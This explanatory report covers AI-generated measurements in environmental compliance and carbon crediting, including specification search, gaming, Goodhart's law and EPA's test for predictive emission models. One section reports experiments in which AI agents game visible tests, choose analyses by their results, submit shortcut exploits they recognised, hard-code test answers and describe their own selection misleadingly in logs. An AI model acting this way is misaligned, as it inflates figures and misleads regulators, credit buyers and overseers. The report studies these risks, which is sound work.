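# AI-generated measurements in environmental compliance and the risk of optimising to the accepted method

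## How environmental compliance is measured, and where AI comes in

Environmental law and carbon markets both depend on quantities that are hard to observe. The law limits how much nitrogen oxide a power plant may emit. A landowner who stores carbon in soil or trees can sell carbon credits. Each credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Before a regulator can act or a buyer can pay, somebody has to measure or estimate the quantity and report it, and somebody else has to check the report. This process is called measurement, reporting and verification (MRV). Digital MRV relies on sensors, satellite data, software and models.

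The true value is the quantity that a rule is meant to control or reward, whether or not anyone can observe it. Examples are the amount of nitrogen oxides that actually left a stack and the amount of carbon that soil actually gained. The accepted method is the procedure, including its pass criteria, that a regulator or credit programme prescribes for producing the official figure. Legal and financial consequences depend on that figure. If it drifts from the true value but still satisfies the accepted method, the plant remains officially compliant and the credits can still be sold.

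### From a raw signal to a finding or a credit

*Emissions Monitoring and Reporting*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sets out the requirement that most large fossil-fuel power plants measure carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide continuously. Usually a gas analyser in the stack does this. Some plants have permission to use a predictive emission monitoring system instead, which EPA defines as equipment that calculates a gas concentration or emission rate from operating measurements, using an equation or computer program. For a gas turbine, those measurements include temperatures, pressures and fuel flows. The plant reports its figures every quarter through EPA software that runs thousands of automated checks, and agency staff audit individual units. The process ends with a finding on whether the plant kept within its limit.

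Credits involve more steps, as an invented farm project with illustrative numbers shows. A project developer signs up 10,000 hectares of farmland and pays the farmers to plough less and plant cover crops. Over five years the soil actually gains 1.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare, or 15,000 tonnes in total. Each tonne of carbon is equivalent to 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which includes the weight of the oxygen, so the gain equals 55,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 30 dollars a tonne, the credits are worth 1.65 million dollars.

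The rate works out at 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare a year, close to the one tonne that *Carbon Farming* (Priyanka, Charan and colleagues, 2026) uses to estimate how much India's farmland might absorb. The one-tonne figure is also a working assumption, and some of the paper's authors work for Boomitra, a carbon-farming company.

Nobody can weigh 15,000 tonnes of carbon spread through the topsoil of 10,000 hectares, so the developer takes soil cores at a limited number of points and combines them with satellite images in a model. The developer uses the model to estimate the carbon in every field at the start and again after five years, then subtracts the baseline from the difference between the two estimates. The baseline is the change that would have occurred without the project. On the example farm, the soil carbon would not have changed, so the baseline is zero and the whole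 gain earns credits.

The developer then writes the result into a report. A verification body, an accredited third-party auditor, examines the report, and the credit programme decides how many credits to issue. A company may buy the credits and count them against its own emissions. Payment is supposed to come last. The World Bank's *What You Need to Know About the Measurement, Reporting, and Verification (MRV)* (2022) describes careful MRV as the condition for payment under the Bank's own purchase agreements.

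### Who gains from which error

A plant operator benefits from a low emissions figure. Suppose a turbine emits 42 parts per million of nitrogen oxides against a limit of 40 (invented numbers). If a model underestimates this by 3 parts per million, the turbine appears to comply, and nobody at the plant has a financial reason to look for the error.

A credit seller gains from a high figure. The figure can be too high because the estimated carbon gain is too large or because the baseline is too pessimistic. If the developer of the example farm persuades the programme that the soil would have lost half a tonne of carbon per hectare without the project, the creditable gain rises from 1.5 to 2 tonnes per hectare. With no change in the soil, the developer gets about 18,000 more credits, worth about 550,000 dollars.

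The total reductions credited can be too high even if every developer reports in good faith. Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Carbon Credit Markets* that selling credits is most attractive to projects that would have gone ahead anyway, or whose baselines happen to be inflated. Those projects can show reductions easily, so they come forward in disproportionate numbers unless strict rules screen them out.

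The two settings also differ in who receives the measurement. A false low reading cheats a regulator, which has inspectors who can check it. A credit buyer can use a certificate equally well to support an offsetting claim whether or not the tonne behind it is real. Delacote and colleagues class credits as credence goods, a category that includes some medical services, because customers can't readily judge their quality even after buying them. Reputation and competition are poor safeguards of quality in such markets.

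The same paper cites a 2024 study by Probst and others suggesting that fewer than 16% of the credits issued to the projects it investigated represented real emissions impacts. Issuing more credits than the tonnes actually reduced or removed is called over-crediting. The estimate suggests that the existing checks miss much of it, and an AI model's output now has to pass the same checks. The estimate covers projects of many kinds, so it doesn't measure how well AI models perform.

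### Who writes the method, who checks it and who pays

EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) sets how closely a predictive system for smokestack emissions must agree with direct measurements before a plant may rely on it. The plant's owner or operator chooses the model and is responsible for carrying out the tests. Using a model is voluntary. When EPA adopted the specification, in *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009), no federal rule required predictive systems, but some firms already had approval to use them in place of analysers and others wanted to do the same.

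In carbon markets, credit programmes approve the methods but often let project developers, who sell the credits, propose them. Delacote and colleagues report that the resulting methods tend to favour developers' interests. Programmes also face a trade-off between setting strict rules and attracting projects.

Checking falls mostly to the verification bodies. The best recent account of their work is the *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets a voluntary quality threshold for credits. The council convened auditors, programmes, developers and outside experts to discuss how well the auditing works. Its review of 14 programmes found about 80 approved verification bodies, only 11 of which were approved by five or more programmes. In most programmes, the verification body is hired and paid directly by the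 developer, who gains from a high figure. Accreditation standards require auditors to be impartial and to manage conflicts of interest, and the council expects programmes to have the power to suspend poor performers, but these safeguards leave the commercial relationship in place.

The scope of the audit matters at least as much as the fee when judging a modelled figure. According to the ICVCM, a verification body's job is mainly to assess conformity with specified criteria, though outsiders often take verification as a judgement of the credits' quality. A verifier on the example farm would check whether the developer took the prescribed cores, ran an approved model and filled in the report correctly. If the approved model overstates soil carbon, a competent and honest verifier can still sign off on the overstated figure.

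### What AI does in the chain, and why people use it

AI does three jobs here. It estimates a quantity, it estimates a baseline, and it drafts or reviews documents.

For the first, the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *Using AI and satellites to verify climate benefits of forests* describes a system that maps tree height, canopy cover and above-ground carbon at a resolution of 30 metres. Researchers at Stanford University, Brown University and the satellite company Planet Labs built it. For the second, Verra (2026), which runs a large credit programme, has released deforestation risk maps for six jurisdictions, for use in crediting projects that protect forest. These maps forecast where trees would have been lost without the projects. Fairly simple statistics can produce such a forecast, but it is an obvious task for machine learning. For the third, the credit registry Isometric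 announced a tool in *Launching AI-assisted validation in Certify* that compares a carbon-removal project's paperwork with Isometric's protocol and flags missing evidence before a human reviews it. Developers can also use AI to draft the paperwork.

The errors differ in kind. Someone with a soil auger or a gas analyser can correct a wrong estimate of a quantity, but no instrument can directly contradict a wrong baseline, because the baseline is hypothetical. A document tool may change which mistakes a human notices even if it has no effect on the figure.

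The case for models is strong, starting with cost. Si, Tarnoczi and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Predictive Emissions Monitoring System Using Open Source Machine Learning Library*, cite estimates that a predictive system costs about half as much to install as a set of continuous gas analysers, and 10 to 20% as much to run and maintain. Models can also provide readings when instruments break down. The same paper describes a European refinery that installed a predictive system as a backup to its analysers and obtained readings more than 99% of the time, within 5% of the physical measurements. When an analyser is out of service, the alternative to a modelled figure is a gap in the record or a number produced by a cruder rule.

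For land, the argument for AI is mostly about coverage. Taking one core per hectare on the example farm at the start and again at the end would require 20,000 cores, which would still sample only a minute fraction of the soil. A map provides estimates for every field, including those nobody visits, and can be updated often. The Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment envisages tropical countries recording changes in tree cover every month and quickly passing payments on to local communities. Planet Labs sells the kind of imagery such a system needs, which is a reason to want outside tests of the maps, but this commercial interest doesn't change the argument about coverage.

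Faster review is the other attraction. A slide in Verra's *April 2026 Stakeholder Update Webinar* (2026) lists a review time of 63 days for a cookstove project in its digital process and 163 days for one in the traditional process. One pair of projects doesn't prove much, but slow manual review is a burden on small developers, who have to finance a project until the credits arrive.

People who build and sell these systems acknowledge the risks too. SustainCERT (2025), a verification company that chaired the group behind a World Bank guidance note on digital MRV, lists opaque algorithms, data tampering, algorithmic bias and conflicts of interest among them. Its summary also calls for rigorous validation of the algorithms.

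### Bias, random error and prediction intervals

Model validation means testing a model's predictions against independent reference measurements, which are trusted direct measurements of the same quantity, such as a stack test for a turbine or a soil core for a field. These measurements are still imperfect. A soil core describes only the spot it came from, and two cores taken a few metres apart can give noticeably different readings. The example farm's true value of 1.5 tonnes per hectare is an assumption. Nobody would know the true value on a real farm, and soil cores would provide the closest available estimate.

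Random error scatters in both directions and shrinks as more predictions go into an average. Divide the example farm into 400 fields of 25 hectares, and assume the model's estimate for a single field typically misses by 2 tonnes per hectare, sometimes high and sometimes low. That is hopeless for any one field, since the typical miss is bigger than the gain itself. But if the errors are independent of one another, the typical error of the average is 2 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.1 tonnes per hectare. Over the whole project that comes to about 3,700 credits, as likely too few as too many. (Neighbouring fields often share soil and weather, so in practice their errors tend to run together and the average improves more slowly.)

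Bias is an error that goes in the same direction on average and does not shrink as more predictions are averaged. Suppose the model's estimates are 0.3 tonnes per hectare too high across the farm. The average will be too high by that amount whether there are 400 fields or 4,000. The developer then receives 11,000 credits, worth $330,000, for carbon that isn't in the ground. Random error matters little to the developer of a large project, so bias has the larger effect on revenue.

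Real models show the same difference between scatter and average error. Si and colleagues trained neural networks to predict nitrogen oxides from a gas-fired unit that produces both power and steam, then tested them on 3,020 examples not used in training. The best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.945 with the measured values, so individual predictions still had errors of varying size. The overall bias was small, however, with predicted and measured emissions differing by only 0.14%. The test examples came from the same unit and the same two years as the training data, so the result does not guarantee a similarly low bias for another turbine, or for the same one after an overhaul.

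A prediction interval is a range within which a measured value should fall with a stated probability. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 1.5 tonnes per hectare for one field, with a 90% prediction interval from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 4.8. If the developer then measured 100 such fields, about 90 of the results should fall within their own intervals. The range for the average of all 400 fields is much narrower, roughly 0.16 either side under the same assumptions. With the bias included, the model's average becomes 1.8, with a 90% range of about 1.64 to 1.96. This range looks precise but excludes the true value of 1.5.

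## How a model can pass the accepted test and still be wrong

An accepted test compares a model's output with a limited set of reference measurements. For a turbine, these might come from a few days of stack tests, and for the example farm, from 60 soil cores (another invented number) that the developer kept out of the model's training data. The model passes if it agrees closely enough with those measurements. The regulator or credit programme then relies on the model for thousands of hours or hectares where nobody took measurements, and it may not be as accurate there.

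It can break down in seven main ways. Only the last of them, falsified data, always requires somebody to be dishonest.

### Seven ways to get a wrong figure through

The test may cover only some of the conditions in which the model will run. Suppose four-fifths of the example farm is loam, where the model is right on average, and the rest is heavy clay, where it overestimates the gain by 1.5 tonnes per hectare. If all 60 cores come from loam, the test will show no bias. Across the whole farm the bias is 0.3 tonnes per hectare, enough to produce the 11,000 unearned credits worked out earlier. This can happen unintentionally, for example because the loam fields are nearer the road. The error looks small overall, but large errors appear in some groups when someone sorts the results by soil type or, for a turbine, by load, fuel or season.

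Test data can also resemble the training data too closely. If the developer takes two cores from each sampled field, trains the model on one and tests it on the other, the model can score well by memorising which of those fields are rich in carbon, but this does not help it estimate carbon in a field without cores.

The developer may build many versions of the model and submit the one with the best-looking result. Each version, or specification, is a complete set of choices about data, input variables, algorithm and settings. Several specifications will often pass the same test but give different totals for the farm, and the developer earns more from the higher totals. Some developers might choose a high one on purpose, but an analyst who keeps adjusting a model until the answer stops looking too low gets much the same result without meaning to. The submitted figure is then near the high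 end of the range from passing specifications, and it tends to fall when somebody refits the model on new data.

A model that fails the test is usually, and rightly, adjusted and retested, but every retest is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a model isn't good enough but has a one-in-ten chance of passing any given test. If the adjustments don't improve it and each test uses fresh measurements, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Reusing the same measurements is worse, because the engineer ends up fitting the model to the quirks of that set, and may sincerely believe that each change was an improvement. A narrow pass after several failures, followed by a poor result on the first measurements not used for tuning, is a sign of this problem.

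Conditions can also drift after approval. Burners wear, sensors age, a plant changes its fuel, or a farm has a run of dry years unlike any in the training data. The model's inputs then start to fall outside the range it was built on, and its errors grow with time since the last test. This too can happen without intent, although an operator who notices that the drift makes the plant look cleaner has little reason to report it.

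A model can also go wrong when people change its inputs. Suppose a soil model relies partly on how green a field looks from space in winter, because the green fields in its training data had cover crops that added carbon. Once payment depends on the model, farmers have a reason to sow whatever greens up fastest, even if it adds little carbon. At a plant, an operator could alter a temperature reading or a control setting that feeds the emissions model. Both are gaming, which means action that improves the measured figure more than the true value. Gaming can be deliberate, as it was for the makers of defeat devices, software that cleaned up a car's exhaust only during an emissions test, but the farmer may be following a seed merchant's advice in good faith. In either case the modelled figure improves, usually soon after the payment or limit takes effect, and independent measurements don't confirm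 the improvement.

A very accurate model can be easier to game than a crude one. Heyen and Holtel (2026), in *Carbon Crediting When Better Measurement Is Not Enough*, therefore treat accuracy and robustness to gaming as separate properties when they work out how much credits should depend on a project's own data.

Finally, somebody may falsify data by inventing soil cores, copying readings from one month to the next or editing the logs. This is always deliberate, but the person who does it may not work for the company that reports the figure. A sampling contractor might invent a few cores to avoid a day's driving, and an honest modeller would then unknowingly train a model on them. Typical signs are duplicate values, too little scatter, and sampling times that no crew could have achieved.

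### How much of this is Goodhart's law

People often group all these failures under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, reviews the UK's troubled experience with a system of monetary control it adopted in 1971. Goodhart (2006) repeats the law's original wording, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

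The history of Goodhart's law is closer to the modelling problem than the slogan suggests. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own later account reposted on a central banking blog, describes how central banks in the early 1970s tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had, until then, followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart meant his remark as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Anyone who invokes the law for a turbine or a soil map therefore still has to explain what broke the relationship.

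*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four forms of the Goodhart effect, which occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure that stands in for it.

The selection form, called regressional, needs only random measurement error and can occur without anyone cheating. A measured figure is the true value plus a random error, so anyone who picks cases with high measured figures picks partly for high true values and partly for errors that happen to be positive. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. For a carbon example, suppose the true gains of many farms vary around 1.5 tonnes per hectare with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.5, and the measurement errors have the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, a farm measured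 at 2.5 tonnes has an expected true gain of only 2.0, because half of its lead over the average is luck.

This problem is worse when a developer chooses among specifications for a single farm. The farm's true gain is 1.5 tonnes whichever specification the developer submits, so all of the apparent improvement is error. Retuning a model until it passes inflates the test score in the same way.

In the extrapolation form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal, pursuing a high figure pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was designed for. A test with limited coverage fits this form only partly. It fits if the developer enrols more clay land after approval because the model gives high figures there, but if the clay was always part of the farm, the developer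 just sampled badly. Drift also falls mostly outside Goodhart's law, because a worn burner would make the model inaccurate even if nobody cared what the figure was.

In the causal form, somebody changes the measure, or something on the path between the measure and the goal, and the two no longer change together. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who raises students' grades without improving their learning. The fast-greening cover crop and the altered temperature reading fit this form well. Falsified data also fit, although describing fraud in terms of a statistical law adds little.

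Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal form for the regulator's own actions. When a different party with different aims does the damage, they call the result adversarial, whether that party works by selection, extrapolation or intervention. One adversarial type is the cobra effect, named after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Plant operators and credit developers have different aims from the regulator, so most deliberate abuse of an environmental model is adversarial. For someone judging a figure, though, it is usually more useful to know how the relationship broke down than who caused it, because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Requiring a developer to settle on a specification in advance prevents selection, but it doesn't prevent the developer from sowing a crop to change what the satellite records.

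### What choosing the best of twenty does to the farm

The example farm shows how large the selection effect can be. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer tries 20 specifications and all of them pass the programme's test. Suppose also that each is right on average, and that its error for the whole farm has a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare. The developer submits the specification with the highest gain.

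If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, which is 1.87 × 0.5, or about 0.93 tonnes. The developer therefore reports a gain of about 2.43 tonnes per hectare when the soil gained 1.5, an overstatement of 62%. Over 10,000 hectares, the excess is roughly 34,000 credits, worth about a million dollars at $30 each. With 100 specifications, the highest estimate is about 2.51 standard deviations above the true value, and the overstatement is 84%.

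Each specification in this example is unbiased. The bias comes entirely from choosing among them, so a reviewer who examined any one specification would find nothing wrong.

Independence is the generous assumption here. Real specifications share soil cores, satellite images and often most of their code, so they tend to be wrong together. To see what that does, split each error into a part that all the specifications have in common and a part peculiar to each one. Picking the highest figure can exploit only the peculiar part, because the common part is the same whichever specification wins. If ρ is the correlation between any two specifications' errors, the peculiar part has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 − ρ), and the expected excess from 20 specifications is

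0.5 × √(1 − ρ) × 1.87 tonnes per hectare.

At a correlation of 0.5, this gives an average excess of 0.66 tonnes, or 44% of the true gain. The other percentages in the table come from the same formula with the appropriate multiplier.

| Specifications tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 27% | 12% |
| 20 | 62% | 44% | 20% |
| 100 | 84% | 59% | 26% |
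| 1,000 | 108% | 76% | 34% |

Five independent attempts already overstate the gain by 39%, and going from 100 to 1,000 attempts adds less to the overstatement than going from 5 to 100. High correlation between the attempts' errors reduces the overstatement a lot, but it doesn't make the submitted figure more accurate in general. The figure still contains the error the attempts share, which can push it up or down by chance, but the developer can't make that error more favourable by choosing among attempts.

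Averaging all 20 specifications removes the selection effect because the low figures count as much as the high ones. The expected error is zero, and if the errors are independent, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.11 tonnes. Choosing one specification in advance also brings the expected error to zero, but the standard deviation stays at 0.5 tonnes. The figure could easily be half a tonne out, though it is as likely to be too low as too high.

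Averaging works only if the developer includes every specification tried, even those that gave disappointing totals. A fixed specification has to be chosen before anyone sees the total it gives for this farm. Neither remedy corrects a bias that all the specifications share, so if they all give estimates that are too high on clay, the average will also be too high.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the severity of the problem depends on how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount. When such differences are common enough, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal. Coding mistakes are one source of large errors in a soil model. Suppose one specification in 50 contains a mistake that adds 2 tonnes per hectare. A search through 20 specifications has a 33% chance of including at least one faulty specification,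 and a search through 100 has an 87% chance. When the search includes one, a developer who always takes the highest figure will usually take the faulty one.

### When software does the searching

The number of specifications an analyst tried used to depend on their patience. Now ordinary tuning software can run through hundreds of settings and keep the one that scores best, and AI agents, meaning language models that can write and run programs on their own, make the less routine choices as well. According to *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026), the time needed to try a new specification has fallen from hours to seconds. The paper also says that AI-assisted work leaves no auditable record by default, whereas an analyst working in the older way had to make an effort to avoid leaving one.

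In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents survey, health and biological data, had each one fit 100 specifications, and asked it to choose one for its final report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Of 160 final reports, 137 passed a methodological review by a different AI model. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training looked at 40 of the analyses, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31 of them. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification, much as a reader of a published paper would, but not the other 99. A verification body that receives one finished soil model is in a similar position. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also concludes that the difficulty with automated analyses is more that there are so many of them than that they are wrong.

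On the example farm, searching 100 specifications with errors correlated at 0.9 would bring in about 14,500 extra credits, worth about $436,000. Fitting a soil model to satellite images costs more than running a regression on survey data, but it would have to cost far more to make the search unprofitable.

Being able to run many analyses quickly is dangerous only if a person or agent then chooses among them by result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested this on simulated data from an imaginary employment programme. They built the data so that the programme had no effect, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". An analysis fixed in advance would give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time by chance. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna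 did so on 97 of 99 datasets. Agents also reported significant results on 97% of 102 datasets from three real studies, in which the researchers had made sure that the treatment had no effect.

They also reran the GPT-6-Luna agents' programs, unchanged, on fresh data that contained no real effect. Only 4.1 to 5.9% of those runs came out significant. The analyses were sound, and choosing them after looking at the data had produced nearly all the false findings. This result is good experimental support for fixing a specification in advance, though it comes from a different kind of data.

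An agent's own explanation is a poor guide to whether selection took place. In another of these experiments, on immigration and support for welfare, an agent wrote in its log that it was running further regressions as a "breadth check" and that results weren't driving its decisions. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent many times on parts of the data. It chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis looked statistically favourable as it did overall.

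It is less clear whether agents will lean towards the result a user wants. Miao and colleagues found that agents given opposing beliefs about immigration reached opposing results from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with the model used in that study, but the effect vanished in two newer models. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that explicitly telling agents to prefer results that fitted a hypothesis barely changed their estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping margins of error. So asking for a striking result has had a large effect, while asking for a particular answer has had a small or inconsistent one. A developer's request for the highest defensible carbon figure falls between the two, and none of these experiments tested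 it.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the soil model. They asked seven AI agents to build prediction models and improve their score on a visible test set, then scored the finished models on hidden data. Each of the three artificial tasks contained a shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on the hidden data. In one task, the same sources, such as users or devices, supplied both training and test examples, so an agent could look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it. The two cores per field created the same problem for the soil model. In the second task, test examples had near-copies in the training set. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so any real gain in the visible score could come only from fitting those particular flips.

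AI judges classed 57.1% of the runs as exploiting a shortcut. The rate was 82.5% on the shared-source task and 16.3% on the coin flips. Adding a warning against shortcuts to the instructions lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. With the three tasks pooled, exploitation was most common in the smallest datasets, at 70.7% with 100 rows, which is a concern for carbon projects with few soil cores.

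These rates need some discounting. The instructions told the agents that the goal was simply to get the best score, so many runs could count as obedience rather than cheating. The agents also ran on models from earlier in 2026 that newer ones have since overtaken. Still, the records of six of the seven agents show that they recognised the shortcut, or doubted its validity, in at least 88% of the runs where both judges agreed they had used one, and submitted the result anyway. Whether this was obedience or cheating hardly matters to someone receiving the finished model, because the visible score was too good either way.

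*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in programming. Agents built software against visible tests that checked each feature separately, and the researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code, one of the leading agents, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, and giving agents more rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap. One agent, asked for a compiler, produced 2,900 lines that mostly stored the answers to the visible tests. A turbine model tested under high load, cold weather and a change of fuel one at a time may have a milder version of this weakness and be less accurate when all three occur together.

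None of these experiments used environmental data, and none of the studies discussed here documents a case of automated model-building inflating an emissions or carbon figure. The risk is an inference from the arithmetic of selection and from how agents behaved on other tasks.

The closest environmental evidence concerns the choice among approved methods and does not involve AI. In *Emissions gaming?*, a 2023 pilot study, Aikman, Dong and colleagues calculated emissions from the activity records of three small and medium-sized companies, using the methods and databases permitted by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for company emissions. The highest figure averaged between 4.6 and 6.7 times the lowest, depending on which databases were available to a company. For one firm that assembles products, estimates of supply chain and other indirect emissions ranged from about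 5,400 to 47,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the same activities. For a professional services firm, the highest total was at most 1.9 times the lowest.

Three firms are a small sample, and the widest gaps come from a method based on spending, which the Protocol treats as a fallback for companies without better data. Aikman and colleagues measured how much choice an accepted method can leave. They didn't show that any of the firms had picked a low figure on purpose. Forest crediting has offered developers a similar choice among methods. An agent would need minutes to find the lowest permitted figure, which an analyst with a spreadsheet could find in an afternoon.

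## Certifying a model that predicts smokestack emissions

A smokestack is one of the easier places to check a modelled figure, because a test crew can measure the gas directly with a probe. Performance Specification 16, the US test for predictive emission monitoring systems, requires such measurements before a plant may rely on a model and at intervals afterwards. The specification guards against several of the failures described above, but simple arithmetic shows that a model can still pass while reading 30% below the true value.

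### How the models work and why US law accepts them

Nitrogen oxides form when nitrogen and oxygen combine in a hot flame, so the amount formed depends on conditions that a turbine's control system already records. Some predictive systems estimate that amount from the recorded conditions using equations from combustion physics. Others use a model fitted to data from a period when a gas analyser was also running. Training a neural network, for example, adjusts its weights until its outputs match the analyser's readings.

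Potts, Hackney and Leontidis (2023), in *Tabular Machine Learning Methods for Predicting Gas Turbine Emissions*, trace predictive systems for turbines back to a 1973 model based on thermodynamics. They also cite neural networks published from 2009 onwards that were accurate to within 10 parts per million (ppm), which is a wide margin if the limit is 40 ppm. In their own comparison, on test-bed data from Siemens turbines, the best machine-learned model's average error for nitrogen oxides was about a seventh of that of the physics-based model Siemens was using. However, they split the data at random, so readings from the same turbines could appear in both the training and the test sets. Such overlap makes a learned model look more accurate than it would be on turbines it was not trained on.

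Before EPA had a general test for predictive systems, applicants worked from its draft guidance, which is still online as *Example Specifications and Test Procedures for Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems* (2020). EPA warned in the guidance that the procedure was not designed to evaluate how a system performs over an extended period. When it replaced the guidance with a binding specification in 2009, EPA explained that it had taken most of the old text from its rules for gas analysers because it had little data on models when it wrote the guidance. It had since collected accuracy tests from a number of installed systems, and the overwhelming majority could repeatedly get within 10% of the reference measurements.

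The final rule was a compromise between accuracy and cost. Some commenters objected to a 10% limit when gas analysers had to meet only 20%. EPA replied that the analyser limit reflected 1970s technology, and kept 10% for concentrations above 100 ppm. It accepted a suggestion to allow 20% between 10 and 100 ppm, and 2 ppm below 10 ppm. Other commenters wanted to drop the quarterly checks, arguing that predictive systems are inherently reliable. EPA refused because nobody had supplied data to support this. It also refused to require the longer trials that emissions trading programmes use, saying these would make predictive systems uneconomic.

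### Before the test crew arrives

The operator first has to state what the model's predictions will be used for. An excess-emissions system reports periods when emissions exceed a threshold. A continual-compliance system produces the figure used to decide whether the plant is meeting its limit, so it has to undergo more tests.

The operator then lists the model's inputs, normally at least three, and sets a minimum and maximum for each. These ranges make up the operating envelope. If an input is outside its range, the emissions figure doesn't count as quality-assured. An operator who can't support the envelope with development data may use the model only within the ranges that occurred during the certification test. EPA also requires an explanation of how weather and season affect the predictions. Operators using a regression model, which includes most neural networks, must also make the training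 data available.

The envelope directly guards against using a model in conditions absent from the data used to build it. But it checks each input separately, so it can admit combinations of weather, load and fuel that never occurred together in that data.

The operator must finish training the model before certification begins. This stops an engineer from adjusting it to fit the test results as they come in. But the specification doesn't limit retries, so an operator whose model fails can keep retraining it until it passes, although each attempt requires a new round of stack measurements.

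### The reference runs and the formulas

A test crew measures the stack gas while the model makes its predictions. Each reference run lasts at least 21 minutes. The crew tests at low load (up to half of the maximum), at high load (80% or more) and at a level in between. An excess-emissions system needs nine runs, three at each load. A continual-compliance system needs 27 runs, nine at each load, which add up to about nine and a half hours of sampling. If the plant burns several fuels that affect emissions differently, the crew repeats the test for each one, unless the model's training already covered them.

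For each run, subtract the model's reading from the reference measurement. Call the average of these differences d, their standard deviation S, and the number of runs n. The confidence coefficient, which allows for the small number of runs, is

cc = t × S / √n

where t comes from a standard statistical table and is 2.306 for nine runs. The relative accuracy is then

RA = (|d| + |cc|) / R × 100%

where R is the average reference measurement. Despite the name, a lower relative accuracy is better. The formula penalises a model both for being wrong on average and for being erratic. A continual-compliance system has to pass at each of the three loads.

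However, if average emissions during the test are less than half the legal limit, R becomes the limit. Commenters had told EPA that small errors in the reference measurement weigh heavily at low concentrations, and dividing by a larger number reduces that problem. It also makes the test abruptly more lenient once average emissions fall below half the limit. With a limit of 100 ppm and a 20% tolerance, |d| and |cc| combined can reach about 10 ppm for a plant averaging 51 ppm, but 20 ppm for a plant averaging 49 ppm.

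The other tests at certification look at the same runs in different ways. The bias test uses only the runs at the middle load. If d is greater than cc, the model reads low by more than chance would easily explain, and the operator must multiply future readings by

B = 1 + |d| / M

where M is the model's average reading. This is the factor that EPA printed in the official rule in 2009. It can only raise a figure. That makes sense if each difference is the reference minus the model, as the order of words in the definition suggests, because a model that reads high then has a negative d and passes.

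The F-test checks whether the model's readings jump around more than the measured ones:

F = variance of the model's readings / variance of the reference measurements

With nine runs at a load, F must not exceed 3.44, so the model's standard deviation can be up to 1.85 times that of the reference measurements. If the reference measurements barely vary, the rule substitutes a minimum standard deviation so that a steady plant doesn't fail for a trivial reason.

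In the last test, the correlation between the model's predictions and the reference measurements across all three loads must be at least 0.8. The rule waives this test for plants whose emissions can't vary enough and in some other cases where a correlation would mean little.

A model can pass both of these tests by responding only to load. Suppose emissions average 20, 40 and 60 ppm at the three loads, with a standard deviation of 5 ppm around each average (invented numbers). A model that always predicted the average for the current load would have a correlation of about 0.96 and an F-value of zero. It would typically pass the relative accuracy and bias tests too. The rule normally requires three inputs, but none of these tests would reveal that two of them had no effect on the model's predictions. Such a model would miss any rise in emissions that happened without a change in load, for example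 from a faulty burner.

The August 2026 version of eCFR's *Appendix B to Part 60*, the government's continuously updated text, does not make clear whether the bias test applies to every system. The summary, testing instructions and calculation section limit the bias, F and correlation tests to continual-compliance systems. But a table of ongoing quality checks lists bias correction for "All" systems, and a later section requires biased data to be corrected, without listing any exception. The narrower reading seems better, because three passages support it and the rule deliberately sets lighter tests for excess-emissions systems. Anyone judging a figure should ask which kind of system produced it and whether the operator applied a bias factor.

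### Two models that pass

Both cases below use invented numbers and nine runs. For a continual-compliance system, these would be the nine runs at middle load.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Emission limit | 80 ppm | 100 ppm |
| Average reference measurement | 50 ppm | 40 ppm |
| Average model reading | 45 ppm | 28 ppm |
| Average difference, d | 5 ppm | 12 ppm |
| Standard deviation of differences, S | 4 ppm | 3 ppm |
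| Confidence coefficient, cc | 3.07 ppm | 2.31 ppm |
| Relative accuracy, dividing by the reference average | 16.1% | 35.8% |
| Relative accuracy under the rule | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| Bias factor, if the bias test applies | 1.11 | 1.43 |

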